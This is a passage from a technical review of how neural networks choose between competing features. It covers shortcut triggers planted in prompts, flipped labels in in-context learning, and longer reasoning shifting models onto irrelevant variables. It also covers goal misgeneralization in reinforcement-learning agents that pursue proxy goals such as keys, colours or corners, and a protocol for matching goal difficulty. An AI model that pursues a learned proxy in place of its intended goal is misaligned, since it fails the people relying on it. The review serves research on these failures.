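| Ambiguous examples only | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Half the examples contradict sentiment | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Label words that hint at the feature | 99.5% | 3.4% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 98.9% | about 15% |
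| Explanation after each example | 73.6% | 49.5% |

Eight examples that contradicted sentiment were enough to make the model classify by topic, but had almost no effect when the intended feature was punctuation. An instruction helped somewhat, though instructions did not help the base model on average. In Redwood Research's contests, an instruction naming the feature also shifted most fine-tuned models. None of the changes got text-davinci-002 to follow punctuation more than half the time.

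The way a prompt describes its examples can also affect which feature a model uses. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) gave models ambiguous examples in which either colour or shape could define a category. The models' preferences differed between images and text descriptions, and the direction of the difference varied by model. In text, the models favoured whichever property the description mentioned first. Reordering two adjectives doesn't change how well either feature predicts the category, so a single ranking of features by ease would miss this effect.

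### Triggers in the prompt

Two findings from 2023 on model size seem to conflict. In one, larger models relied more on shortcuts in the prompt, and in the other, they were better at following examples that contradicted the answers they would otherwise give.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts for classifying reviews and social media posts. Each prompt had four examples, and they ended every example of one label with a trigger, which was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The labels in the prompt could therefore be predicted from either the trigger or the meaning of the text. At test time, they added the trigger to inputs with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. The table shows their figures for OPT, an open family of language models, averaged over four datasets.

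| OPT model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with word | Drop with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but the trend is uneven. The loss of accuracy caused by the word trigger increases sharply only at 13 billion parameters, and the loss caused by the sentence trigger is nearly the same across model sizes. The largest model also started with higher accuracy, so it had more to lose. With the sentence trigger, it still got 57.1% of the inputs right, slightly more than the smallest model's 54.5%.

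The contrast is sharper in GPT-2, where the word trigger lowered the base version's score by 1.0 points on average and the large version's by 33.7. But the base version scored only 50% to 52% without any trigger, which is chance on these tasks, so its small drop does not show that it relied on the meaning of the text rather than the trigger. OPT showed the opposite trend on a task that required finding a film director's name in a sentence. Word triggers around the name lowered the smallest model's score by 15.6 points and the largest model's by 6.6.

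The models could pick up a shortcut from a single example. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger that appeared in one lowered accuracy more than a trigger that appeared in four. Adding more examples reduced the drop, as one would expect if the extra text helped the models recognize the task.

### Labels that contradict their meaning

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with 16 examples per class in which the labels were flipped, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model's accuracy stays well above 50% if it ignores the flipped labels and falls below 50% if it follows them.

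Across GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM, only the larger or more recent models scored clearly below 50% when the labels were flipped. The score of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models' scores stayed relatively flat. The scores of GPT-3 models, up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%, so these models stopped relying on the labels' usual meaning without adopting the new one. The best evidence about size comes from Google's PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which had the same training data and procedure. Their lowest score was 31%.

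Instruction tuning had the opposite effect. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall below chance at any size. When Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with the unrelated words "foo" and "bar", instruction tuning helped, and the smallest Flan-PaLM outperformed the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. Larger models also lost less accuracy than small ones after this change.

The two studies measure different things. In Tang and colleagues' prompts, two properties of the input fit the labels, and the test shows which one the model uses. In the flipped-label prompts, sentiment is unambiguously the relevant property, and the test shows whether the model takes the link between sentiment and label from the prompt or from the labels' usual meanings. Following a flipped label is therefore no evidence that a model prefers complex features to simple ones.

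Both results could still come from one change, which is that the examples influence the answer more in larger models. In an invented example, the usual meaning of the labels favors one answer by 3 nats in a small model, and a pattern in the prompt favors the other by 2, so the model follows the meaning. In a larger model, the values are 4 and 5 nats, so it follows the pattern. This is the intended behavior if the pattern is a set of flipped labels, but a shortcut if the pattern is a trigger word. The example simplifies Tang and colleagues' setup, where the examples also support the intended feature. Their models are also in the size range where Wei and colleagues found little ability to override the labels' meaning.

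### Model size in newer tests

Small models still fail to adopt flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples, and scored 47.4% when given eight flipped ones. It followed the flipped labels about half the time, much as the GPT-3 models had done. The paper's main measure is the rate of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is always zero because no answer can match both, so the evidence comes from the accuracy figures. Most of the eight models are instruction-tuned, which may have made it harder for them to learn flipped labels. An earlier study of LLaMA and Falcon models, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), also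 found that flipped labels usually made performance significantly worse.

Llama's accuracy on sentiment fell by 5 to 10 points with one flipped example and by more than 40 with eight, so a prompt with more than eight might have pushed it below chance. Krishna Kumar's largest model also has only 12 billion parameters, so the study supports the older finding about small models but doesn't show whether current large models can flip their answers.

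Larger models learn more from the prompt only in some model families. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models, from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, an artificial language whose strings follow a fixed grammar. They gave the same strings either as fine-tuning data or as examples in the prompt, then checked whether each model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with one error. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

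Fine-tuning on 512 examples brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. In the Qwen, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the largest model learned best from the prompt, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral outperformed the 12-billion one. Among the OPT models, the one with 1.3 billion parameters did best, followed by those with 6.7 billion and 2.7 billion. The 2.7-billion model also had the smallest drop from Tang and colleagues' word trigger. This fits the idea that models which learn more from a prompt also learn more of its shortcuts, but three models are far too few to establish it.

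Although Ghosh and colleagues did not make two features compete, they found that changing the symbols of the language while keeping its grammar affected prompting much more than fine-tuning. Symbols that the models had rarely seen in pretraining gave the worst results. So a pattern that is easy to learn from a prompt in one notation may be hard to learn in another. They also found that the difficulty of each string for a fine-tuned model correlated positively with its difficulty for the same model when prompted, but the correlation was below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples rose. A preference measured in fine-tuned models is therefore an imperfect guide to what the same models will do with examples in a prompt.

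*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) is the most direct recent test of ambiguity at different model sizes. It tests two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on two tasks. Each model sees either ambiguous examples or examples that identify the intended rule, then answers the same test questions. On both tasks and at both sizes, the identifying examples gave higher accuracy, and their advantage generally grew as the prompt went from two to eight examples. Accuracy doesn't show which wrong rule a model followed, so these results don't settle whether the larger model was more or less likely to use a shortcut.

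So Tang and colleagues' claim about size has little support beyond GPT-2 and OPT, and the evidence is mixed even for those models. Murray and colleagues also found no clear trend with size for correlations learned in fine-tuning.

### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning can change which feature they use. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked nine models to predict students' grades from lifestyle details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Study hours predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, while several other variables had little or no relation to grades. Without examples in the prompt, the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what affects grades.

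With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly tracked study hours. With longer reasoning, they tracked sleep and stress more, and its error rose. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got consistently worse as the amount increased, but Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend. When the models chose how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning.

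Examples in the prompt largely corrected the problem. All nine models made smaller errors when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades. With these examples, the error of eight models hardly changed with the length of the reasoning. The reasoning texts suggest that the models looked for the most similar students among the examples and used their grades to guide the prediction. Unlike an ambiguous training set, these examples contained evidence against relying on the irrelevant variables.

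Gema and colleagues tested only models from 2025 and varied the length of their reasoning rather than their size. They also ran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and found that longer reasoning barely lowered accuracy. So longer reasoning does not necessarily hurt performance on tasks where larger models do worse.

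## Goals that compete in reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning and prompting, researchers choose every example the model sees, but in reinforcement learning the data also depend on what the agent does. An agent gets feedback only on actions it has taken, so it can't learn from a reward it never reaches. A goal can therefore be hard to learn either because the relevant features are hard to learn or because the agent rarely reaches the reward.

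A goal's *perceptual difficulty* is how much data the network needs before it can recognize the goal in its observations, for example by locating the coin on the screen. This is the extractability of the feature that identifies the goal. The goal's *behavioural difficulty* is how much experience the network needs to achieve the goal reliably once it can recognize it. A tiny object in the next square of a maze is perceptually hard and behaviourally easy, while a bright flag at the end of a long obstacle course is the reverse.

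Exploration can turn a moderate difference in behavioural difficulty into a large one. Suppose an untrained agent has a 1% chance per step of stumbling on one goal and a 0.01% chance of stumbling on another. In 200-step episodes, it will find the first goal about 87% of the time and the second about 2% of the time.

Langosco and colleagues give an example in which the easier goal is a step towards the intended one. Their agent collected keys to open chests in a maze, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that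 the agent learned to value keys because agents come across keys more often than they open chests.

### Training amplifies a head start

If two policies earn the same reward, the one the model already follows more often can gain further ground during training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a simplified model that follows policy i with probability wᵢ. Training changes only these probabilities, through scores ηᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ). If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ and the whole mixture earns J, gradient ascent on J changes the scores at the rate

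dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − J)

Suppose policy s pursues a shortcut, policy t pursues the intended goal, and both earn the maximum reward r*. If w_s and w_t are their weights in the mixture and J is the mixture's expected reward, the logarithm of w_s/w_t changes at the rate (w_s − w_t)(r* − J). If the shortcut starts with the larger weight, w_s/w_t therefore grows until the mixture reaches the maximum reward.

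For example, suppose the model starts by following the shortcut 2% of the time and the intended goal 1% of the time, and earns nothing otherwise. By the time it earns 90% of the maximum reward, it follows the shortcut about 85% of the time and the intended goal about 5%. The ratio has risen from 2:1 to about 16:1. In the two-feature linear model, by contrast, each feature's share of the score stays constant throughout training.

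Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, and it estimates the gradient from samples. Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model behaves like such a mixture. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labeled "Distribution: A" and refused when they were labeled "Distribution: B", and Bob did the opposite. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to 0% with label B.

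The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so this kind of selection is not limited to very small models. But Alice earned more than Bob in training, so the experiment doesn't test how training selects between two equally rewarded policies.

### Language models rewarded for positive or negative text

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether relative extractability predicts which feature a model adopts when it learns from rewards. They adapted Lovering and colleagues' supervised experiment. The smallest GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier scored the results. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the intended feature, and negative text earned one if it did not. The table lists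 the features and their description lengths in bits.

| Intended feature of the prompt | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Relative extractability | Ease gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a hyphen | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | −2.4 |
| Rating of at least 6/10 | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | −0.8 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | −0.6 |
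| Dollar sign (second if both occur) | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | +0.4 |
| Dollar sign (first if both occur) | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | +0.7 |
| Starts with a hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | +2.5 |

Without counterexamples, the reward on conflict prompts rose with relative extractability. The models also needed more counterexamples when the intended feature was harder to learn. To earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, they needed no counterexamples for the easiest intended features, but a counterexample rate of 0.01 for "film", 0.05 for the rating and 0.5 for the number of spaces.

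The evidence is weaker than six rows suggest. Cruz and colleagues designed the number-of-spaces feature to be practically impossible to extract, so the top and bottom rows partly test whether the model can learn a feature at all. The relative extractabilities for "film" and the rating are 0.65 and 0.57, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. That is a small difference to explain a fivefold difference in the counterexamples needed. Cruz and colleagues also left out training runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature.

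Counterexamples sometimes taught the model the wrong behavior. When the intended feature was the number of spaces and the counterexample rate was 0.5, the reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. At that rate, only a quarter of the training prompts call for positive text, so this policy is right 75% of the time. The model also continued to struggle on prompts with only the intended feature, which never occurred in training. Counterexamples helped on those prompts in the rating task, but mostly not when the intended feature was hard.

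The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 large and again found that the reward on conflict prompts rose with relative extractability. This suggests that the large model also tends to use features that are easy for the small model. The researchers used the smaller model's description lengths for both models, so the result cannot show whether the ease gap is narrower or wider in the large model.

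Developers do not know in advance how many counterexamples an agent needs to learn a hard goal. In reinforcement learning, a training program can get around this by generating new levels in response to what the agent does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training that favours levels with high *regret*, the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy would earn. An agent that pursues a proxy has high regret on exactly the levels where the proxy and the true goal diverge, so the program produces more of them. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also earns within ε of the maximum on any mixture of the levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but did not always find such a policy.

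### A yellow gem and a red line

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. It seems to prefer colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that objects can disappear when the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Suppose that the two disappear independently, and that an agent without a colour preference goes to the visible object when it can see only one and otherwise chooses at random. That agent would reach the gem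 first in 65% of levels, so invisibility explains some, but not all, of the 89%.

They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line.

The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow object shows up in the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line from either. On a black background, a red line is missing from the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid sees only the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by offering agents a red line and a green line on black. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the two lines explained 56%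 of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Some of the apparent preference for colour is therefore a difference in perceptual difficulty, which depends on the grid the network happened to use. This explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers had expected no misgeneralization and could not explain the result.

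Rare outcomes also depended on the random seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

### The preferences of 298 agents

An agent can also learn more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

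Brown and Young therefore measured how strong each agent's preferences were. Each of their 298 agents learned to reach an object of one colour (black, red or blue) and one shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some then trained on a different object, and some saw distracting objects during training. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never been trained to reach, and recorded which object it reached first.

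Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with *Elo scores*, one number per object. As with the feature strengths in Redwood Research's contests, the difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were thus fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this.

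Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest.

Brown and Young describe these differences with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. They fitted one set of numbers, M, to all the agents. M_cc and M_hh measure how strongly a colour c and a shape h drive generalization, and M_ch measures how much training on one raises or lowers the value of the other. If all values start at zero, the colour's share of the trained object's value is

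(M_cc + M_ch) / (M_cc + 2M_ch + M_hh)

The diagonal entries play the role of the squared strengths a_s² and a_t² in the two-feature linear model. With the fitted numbers, the shares are:

| Training object | Colour's share | Shape's share |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Blue plus | 45% | 55% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black ring | 23% | 77% |

Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features that only the first object had. A feature common to both objects gained more value, which limited how much value the new feature gained. In the model, training on an object stops once its total value reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 on the model's scale. After an agent trains on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42% of that value because it is red, so the second stage adds less. The cross shape ends up with a value of 0.36, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained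 only on the red cross, and red ends up with 1.07 instead of 0.47. These figures assume starting values of zero. The fitted starting values are below zero, which changes the figures but not the pattern.

A version of the model that used only the last training stage predicted the agents' choices much worse than the full model (an error of 0.204 against 0.151). A version that used all the stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model (0.153). The agents' choices therefore depended heavily on what they had trained on, but usually little on the order. Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than the result for any single agent.

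### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. That bias can't explain why the studies' results differ, because Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network. Three differences in the set-ups are more likely causes.

Low resolution explains only part of the agents' preference for colour over shape. In the largest mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the agent sees each object as one to four coloured pixels, which leaves almost no shape to recognize. Brown and Young draw each square of the maze with 16 × 16 pixels. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified maze, where the shapes were visible.

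The colours also differ. Yellow appears in two of the three grids, and an agent that relies on one of those two may not see the competing object. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single grid. Their black objects are the same colour as the walls, so an agent trained on one has to rely more on shape to tell it from a wall.

Langosco and colleagues tested one colour and one shape, whereas Brown and Young averaged over several. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue, against 3.5 for the diamond, 6.1 for both the plus and the ring, and 8.9 for the cross. If their training mazes had contained only red diamonds, they would probably have concluded that colour is stronger. Neither colour nor shape is easier to learn in general, and each experiment compares particular colours and shapes as they appear in the agent's input.

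### Network size

None of these maze studies varied the size of the network. Langosco and colleagues' network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, while Brown and Young's has 4.8 million parameters and three convolutional layers. The network with more parameters favoured shape, but the mazes, objects and training also differed. Parameter counts are a poor way to compare these networks, because about 4.7 million of Brown and Young's parameters are in a single layer.

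Testing the effect of model size would require many agents at each size, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone can change an agent's preference. Their simplified maze makes this practical because one training run takes about 40 minutes on a GPU, compared with 40 hours for the original maze. At that rate, training 100 agents at each of four sizes would take about 270 hours, plus the extra time needed for larger networks.

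Researchers have varied network size in agents with one goal at a time, mostly to improve performance. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own training method with an older one on simulated robots. With the new method, a humanoid began to reach its goal only when the network had 8 layers, and with 32 layers it stayed at the goal for nearly 600 of 1,000 steps. On an easy task, pushing an object with a robot arm, 4 layers were enough for about 800 steps at the goal, and more layers made no difference. The older method needed 16 layers to do as well on the arm task. The depth needed to reach a goal therefore depends on both the goal and the training method.

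Deeper networks could do better because they learn more from the same experience or because they collect better experience. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) tests these explanations separately by having one network act while a deep and a shallow network both learn from the data it collects. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested when the acting network was deep, but both did about equally badly when the data covered too little of the environment.

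These agents did not have to choose between goals, but the results suggest how size could affect such a choice. If the intended goal is behaviourally hard, a shallow network may reach it too rarely to learn it, and will learn an easier proxy instead. A deeper network may reach both, which would narrow the difference in behavioural difficulty but not necessarily in perceptual difficulty. The deeper network might still not pursue the intended goal. If it finds the proxy sooner, Barzdukas and colleagues' result suggests that training could amplify that lead.

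## How to match two goals in difficulty

The maze studies compared colours and shapes without first making them equally easy to learn. To find out whether a network has a preference that ease of learning cannot explain, researchers must make the two goals equally hard. Any preference that remains is the *residual preference*. The steps below draw on several studies, mostly of image classifiers.

### Train on each goal alone

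Researchers begin by training a separate copy of the network on each goal and making sure the other feature can't help, for example by holding it constant. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz and colleagues followed Lovering and colleagues in measuring the intended feature on prompts that all contained the spurious one, and the spurious feature on prompts that never contained the intended one.

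The other way is to vary the irrelevant feature independently. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of a different letter. They trained some networks to name the large letter (the shape) and others to name the small one (the texture), using from 5% to 100% of the data. Both tasks use the same 26 letters, so they have the same best possible accuracy. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn shape than texture.

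Three measurements are useful at this stage:

- The number of examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy is easy to interpret, but it depends on the accuracy chosen.
- Description length takes the whole learning curve into account.
- Final performance shows whether the network can learn the goal at all. If it gets one goal right 99% of the time and the other only 85%, the two will not be equally useful to it in training.

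Comparing the full learning curves also helps, because two features may reach 90% accuracy after the same number of examples even though one starts to improve much earlier. When both are present, learning the feature that improves earlier can raise the margins and leave little gradient for learning the other.

Repeating each measurement shows how closely two goals can be matched. Cruz and colleagues trained each probe with five random seeds. In a version of their experiment that rewarded toxic or non-toxic text, relative extractability ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, with standard deviations of 13% to 20% of each value. A ratio of 1.1 from a single probe run is therefore hard to distinguish from 1. Researchers can set a tolerance in advance, such as an ease gap within 0.25 of zero.

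### Adjust the stimuli until the curves meet

The next step is to make the easier feature harder to learn, or the harder one easier, and measure both again. In images, a simple way to do this is to change the number of pixels a feature covers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, drew three shapes, three textures and four colours at different sizes and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The network preferred features with more pixels, whatever their type. They also weakened a colour without changing its size, by varying its hue from image to image or by blending it towards another colour in the set.

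Hermann and colleagues used amplification and nesting for the same purpose in artificial data, and made similar adjustments to the Waterbirds photographs. They enlarged the bird, removed tiles of the background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. Most of these changes made networks rely more on the bird when it conflicted with the background. The changes also had an effect when the team retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, so researchers can adjust how easy a feature is to learn even when they can't change the pretraining.

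A setting that balances two features for one network may not do so for another. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) took the shape-and-texture conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues and faded the background texture to white in six steps. They then gave each network three images and checked whether its activations for the first were closer to those for an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape in 2% of cases. With a white background, it did so in slightly more than half, while several other networks reached 70% to 80% and one trained without labels reached almost 100%.

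An untrained network also tended to match by shape, so overlapping pixels might have explained the result. When Tartaglini and colleagues resized the objects and moved them to random positions, the networks still matched by shape more than half the time.

Researchers can also adjust how complex a feature is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits were coloured, and each image had a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. A larger bank makes the watermark harder to use, because the network has to memorize more patterns.

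In text, the corresponding adjustment is to change a feature's intensity, such as the number of false claims in a passage. In Redwood Research's contests, greater intensity shifted fine-tuned models by 6.7 nats on average when the two features were nearly tied, but by only 2.2 nats when they were far apart. Changing intensity may therefore work for small adjustments but not for closing a large gap.

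In mazes, one goal can also be harder to reach than the other. Researchers can place the goals so that an untrained agent reaches each equally often, for example by moving the more accessible one further from the start. They don't need to do this when the goals are the colour and shape of one object, since the agent reaches both at once.

An adjustment often changes both features. For example, enlarging a red cross makes both its colour and its shape easier to detect, so researchers have to repeat both single-goal measurements after every change.

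### Counterbalance

The experiment needs several colours and several shapes, because red and a cross can be equally hard to learn without colour and shape being equally hard in general. Wolff and Wolff divided the 45 possible pairs of their ten features into nine training sets of five classes, one pair per class, so that each feature appeared once in every set and with a different partner each time. They then tested the networks on all 45 pairs.

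They also reversed the sizes, giving the most pixels to the features that previously had the fewest. The network's order of preference reversed too, which is good evidence that it was responding to size rather than to colour, shape or texture. But each size group had only one or two features of each type, so a small preference for one type could have gone unnoticed.

Researchers should also reverse the pairing of values. If one group of networks trains on red crosses against blue rings, another should train on red rings against blue crosses. Redwood Research's models switched between relying on mood and relying on confidence when the pairing changed, and testing only one pairing would not have shown this.

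The last swap is between the intended and spurious roles. Fully ambiguous training data are the same whichever feature is intended, so this swap matters only once researchers add counterexamples. The experiment should therefore include some runs with counterexamples to colour and others with counterexamples to shape.

### Measure preference over many seeds

After training networks on ambiguous data, researchers test each one on conflict inputs. The random seed can change a network's preference, so each network counts as one observation, however many inputs it sees. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each of their 100 agents on the same 1,000 new mazes. They removed dead ends so that no agent had to cross one object to reach the other, and they ended each episode when the agent touched either object.

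The researchers measured competence as well as preference, because a confused agent will reach each object first about half the time, which looks like having no preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took 96. When the researchers replaced the red line with a blue one, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate, so their choices were weak evidence of which object they preferred.

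Competent agents also touch the wrong object by accident. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek paired the yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible one first about 20% of the time. If the same rate applies to both objects, and an agent seeks the colour in a share c of the mazes and the shape in the rest, it will reach the colour first in a share

0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

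An observed 62% would then correspond to seeking the colour 70% of the time.

Models that score near 50% can still use the features in different ways. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed three training sets to distinguish these ways. In their illustration, colour determines an object's name, and the test object is always a green circle.

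| Training set | Objects and their names | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | green diamond "dax"; purple circle "fep" | which feature the learner prefers |
| Zero-shot | green diamond "dax"; purple diamond "fep" | whether it can use colour with a new shape |
| Partial exposure | green diamond "dax"; purple diamond "fep"; purple circle "fep" | whether it still uses shape after evidence that colour decides |

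Their measure of *feature-level bias* is the accuracy after conflict training minus 0.5. *Exemplar bias*, the tendency to classify by overall similarity to past examples rather than by the one feature that matters, is the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. In one test, a small LSTM classified film reviews by sentiment, and the irrelevant feature was the word "film". Accuracy was 19.7% after conflict training, 84% after zero-shot training and 30.1% after partial exposure, so the network relied more on the word than on sentiment and had a large exemplar bias.

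Dasgupta and colleagues repeated this on celebrity photographs. Networks had almost no bias toward either an open mouth or lipstick. Even when networks had no bias toward either feature, training on part of the irrelevant feature's range tended to lower accuracy. The feature-level bias for each pair was consistent across networks with 10 to 34 layers and widths from 2 to 64. This is evidence against a strong effect of size in networks trained from scratch, though the study covers only six pairs.

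### Count the counterexamples that offset a gap

Researchers can also measure how many counterexamples a network needs before it gives up the easier feature. This *exchange rate* expresses the ease gap in amounts of training data. Marty and colleagues derive a prediction for it by treating a network as a learner that minimizes a total description length

L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs because it predicts imperfectly. Let L_s and D_s stand for the rule that uses the spurious feature, and L_t and D_t for the rule that uses the intended one. The learner switches to the intended feature when

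N > (L_t − L_s) / (D_s − D_t)

If the data are fully ambiguous, D_s equals D_t, so the learner keeps the simpler rule no matter how much data it sees. If the intended feature is always right and the two features disagree in a share r of the examples, spread evenly over both labels, encoding the labels with the spurious feature takes H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) extra bits per label. The learner switches to the intended feature when N·H(r) exceeds L_t − L_s.

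The hypothetical small model needed 800 bits for the intended feature and 200 for the spurious one, and these description lengths can serve as estimates of L_t and L_s. With 10,000 training examples, about 70 counterexamples (0.7%) are enough. With 100,000, about 48 (0.05%) are enough. The required number falls by about a third while the share falls roughly fifteenfold, which fits Redwood Research's finding that the number of counterexamples matters rather than the share.

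The formula depends on the difference in bits, while the ease gap depends on the ratio. A larger model that needs 400 and 100 bits for the two features has the same ease gap of −2, but with 10,000 examples it should need only about 31 counterexamples. Two pairs of features can therefore have the same ease gap but different exchange rates, so a study should report both.

Marty and colleagues report that, as the amount of data grew, networks moved between features on their digit images in the order the theory predicts. But gradient descent does not search over all rules for the shortest description, so the counts above are rough guides. More data can also move a learner from the intended feature to a complex but slightly more predictive one, such as the watermark, so comparisons should keep the amount of data fixed.

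### A worked example with colour and shape

Suppose researchers want to know whether a small network is more likely to learn colour goals than shape goals. Each maze contains a target and a decoy. Reaching the target earns a reward, and reaching the decoy ends the episode without one. In the ambiguous training mazes, the target is a red cross and the decoy is a blue ring, so "go to the red object" and "go to the cross" earn the same reward.

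The researchers first train agents on each goal alone. For the colour goal, they use a red target and a blue decoy with random shapes. For the shape goal, they use a cross as the target and a ring as the decoy, with random colours. They count the episodes until agents reach the target before the decoy in 90% of new mazes. They also measure description length on images of the objects, without the fixed first block.

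| Version of the objects | Episodes, colour | Episodes, shape | Bits, colour | Bits, shape | Ease gap | Final success, colour / shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, pure colours | 10,000 | 80,000 | 60 | 480 | −3.0 | 98% / 91% |
| Large, pure colours | 8,000 | 32,000 | 50 | 200 | −2.0 | 98% / 97% |
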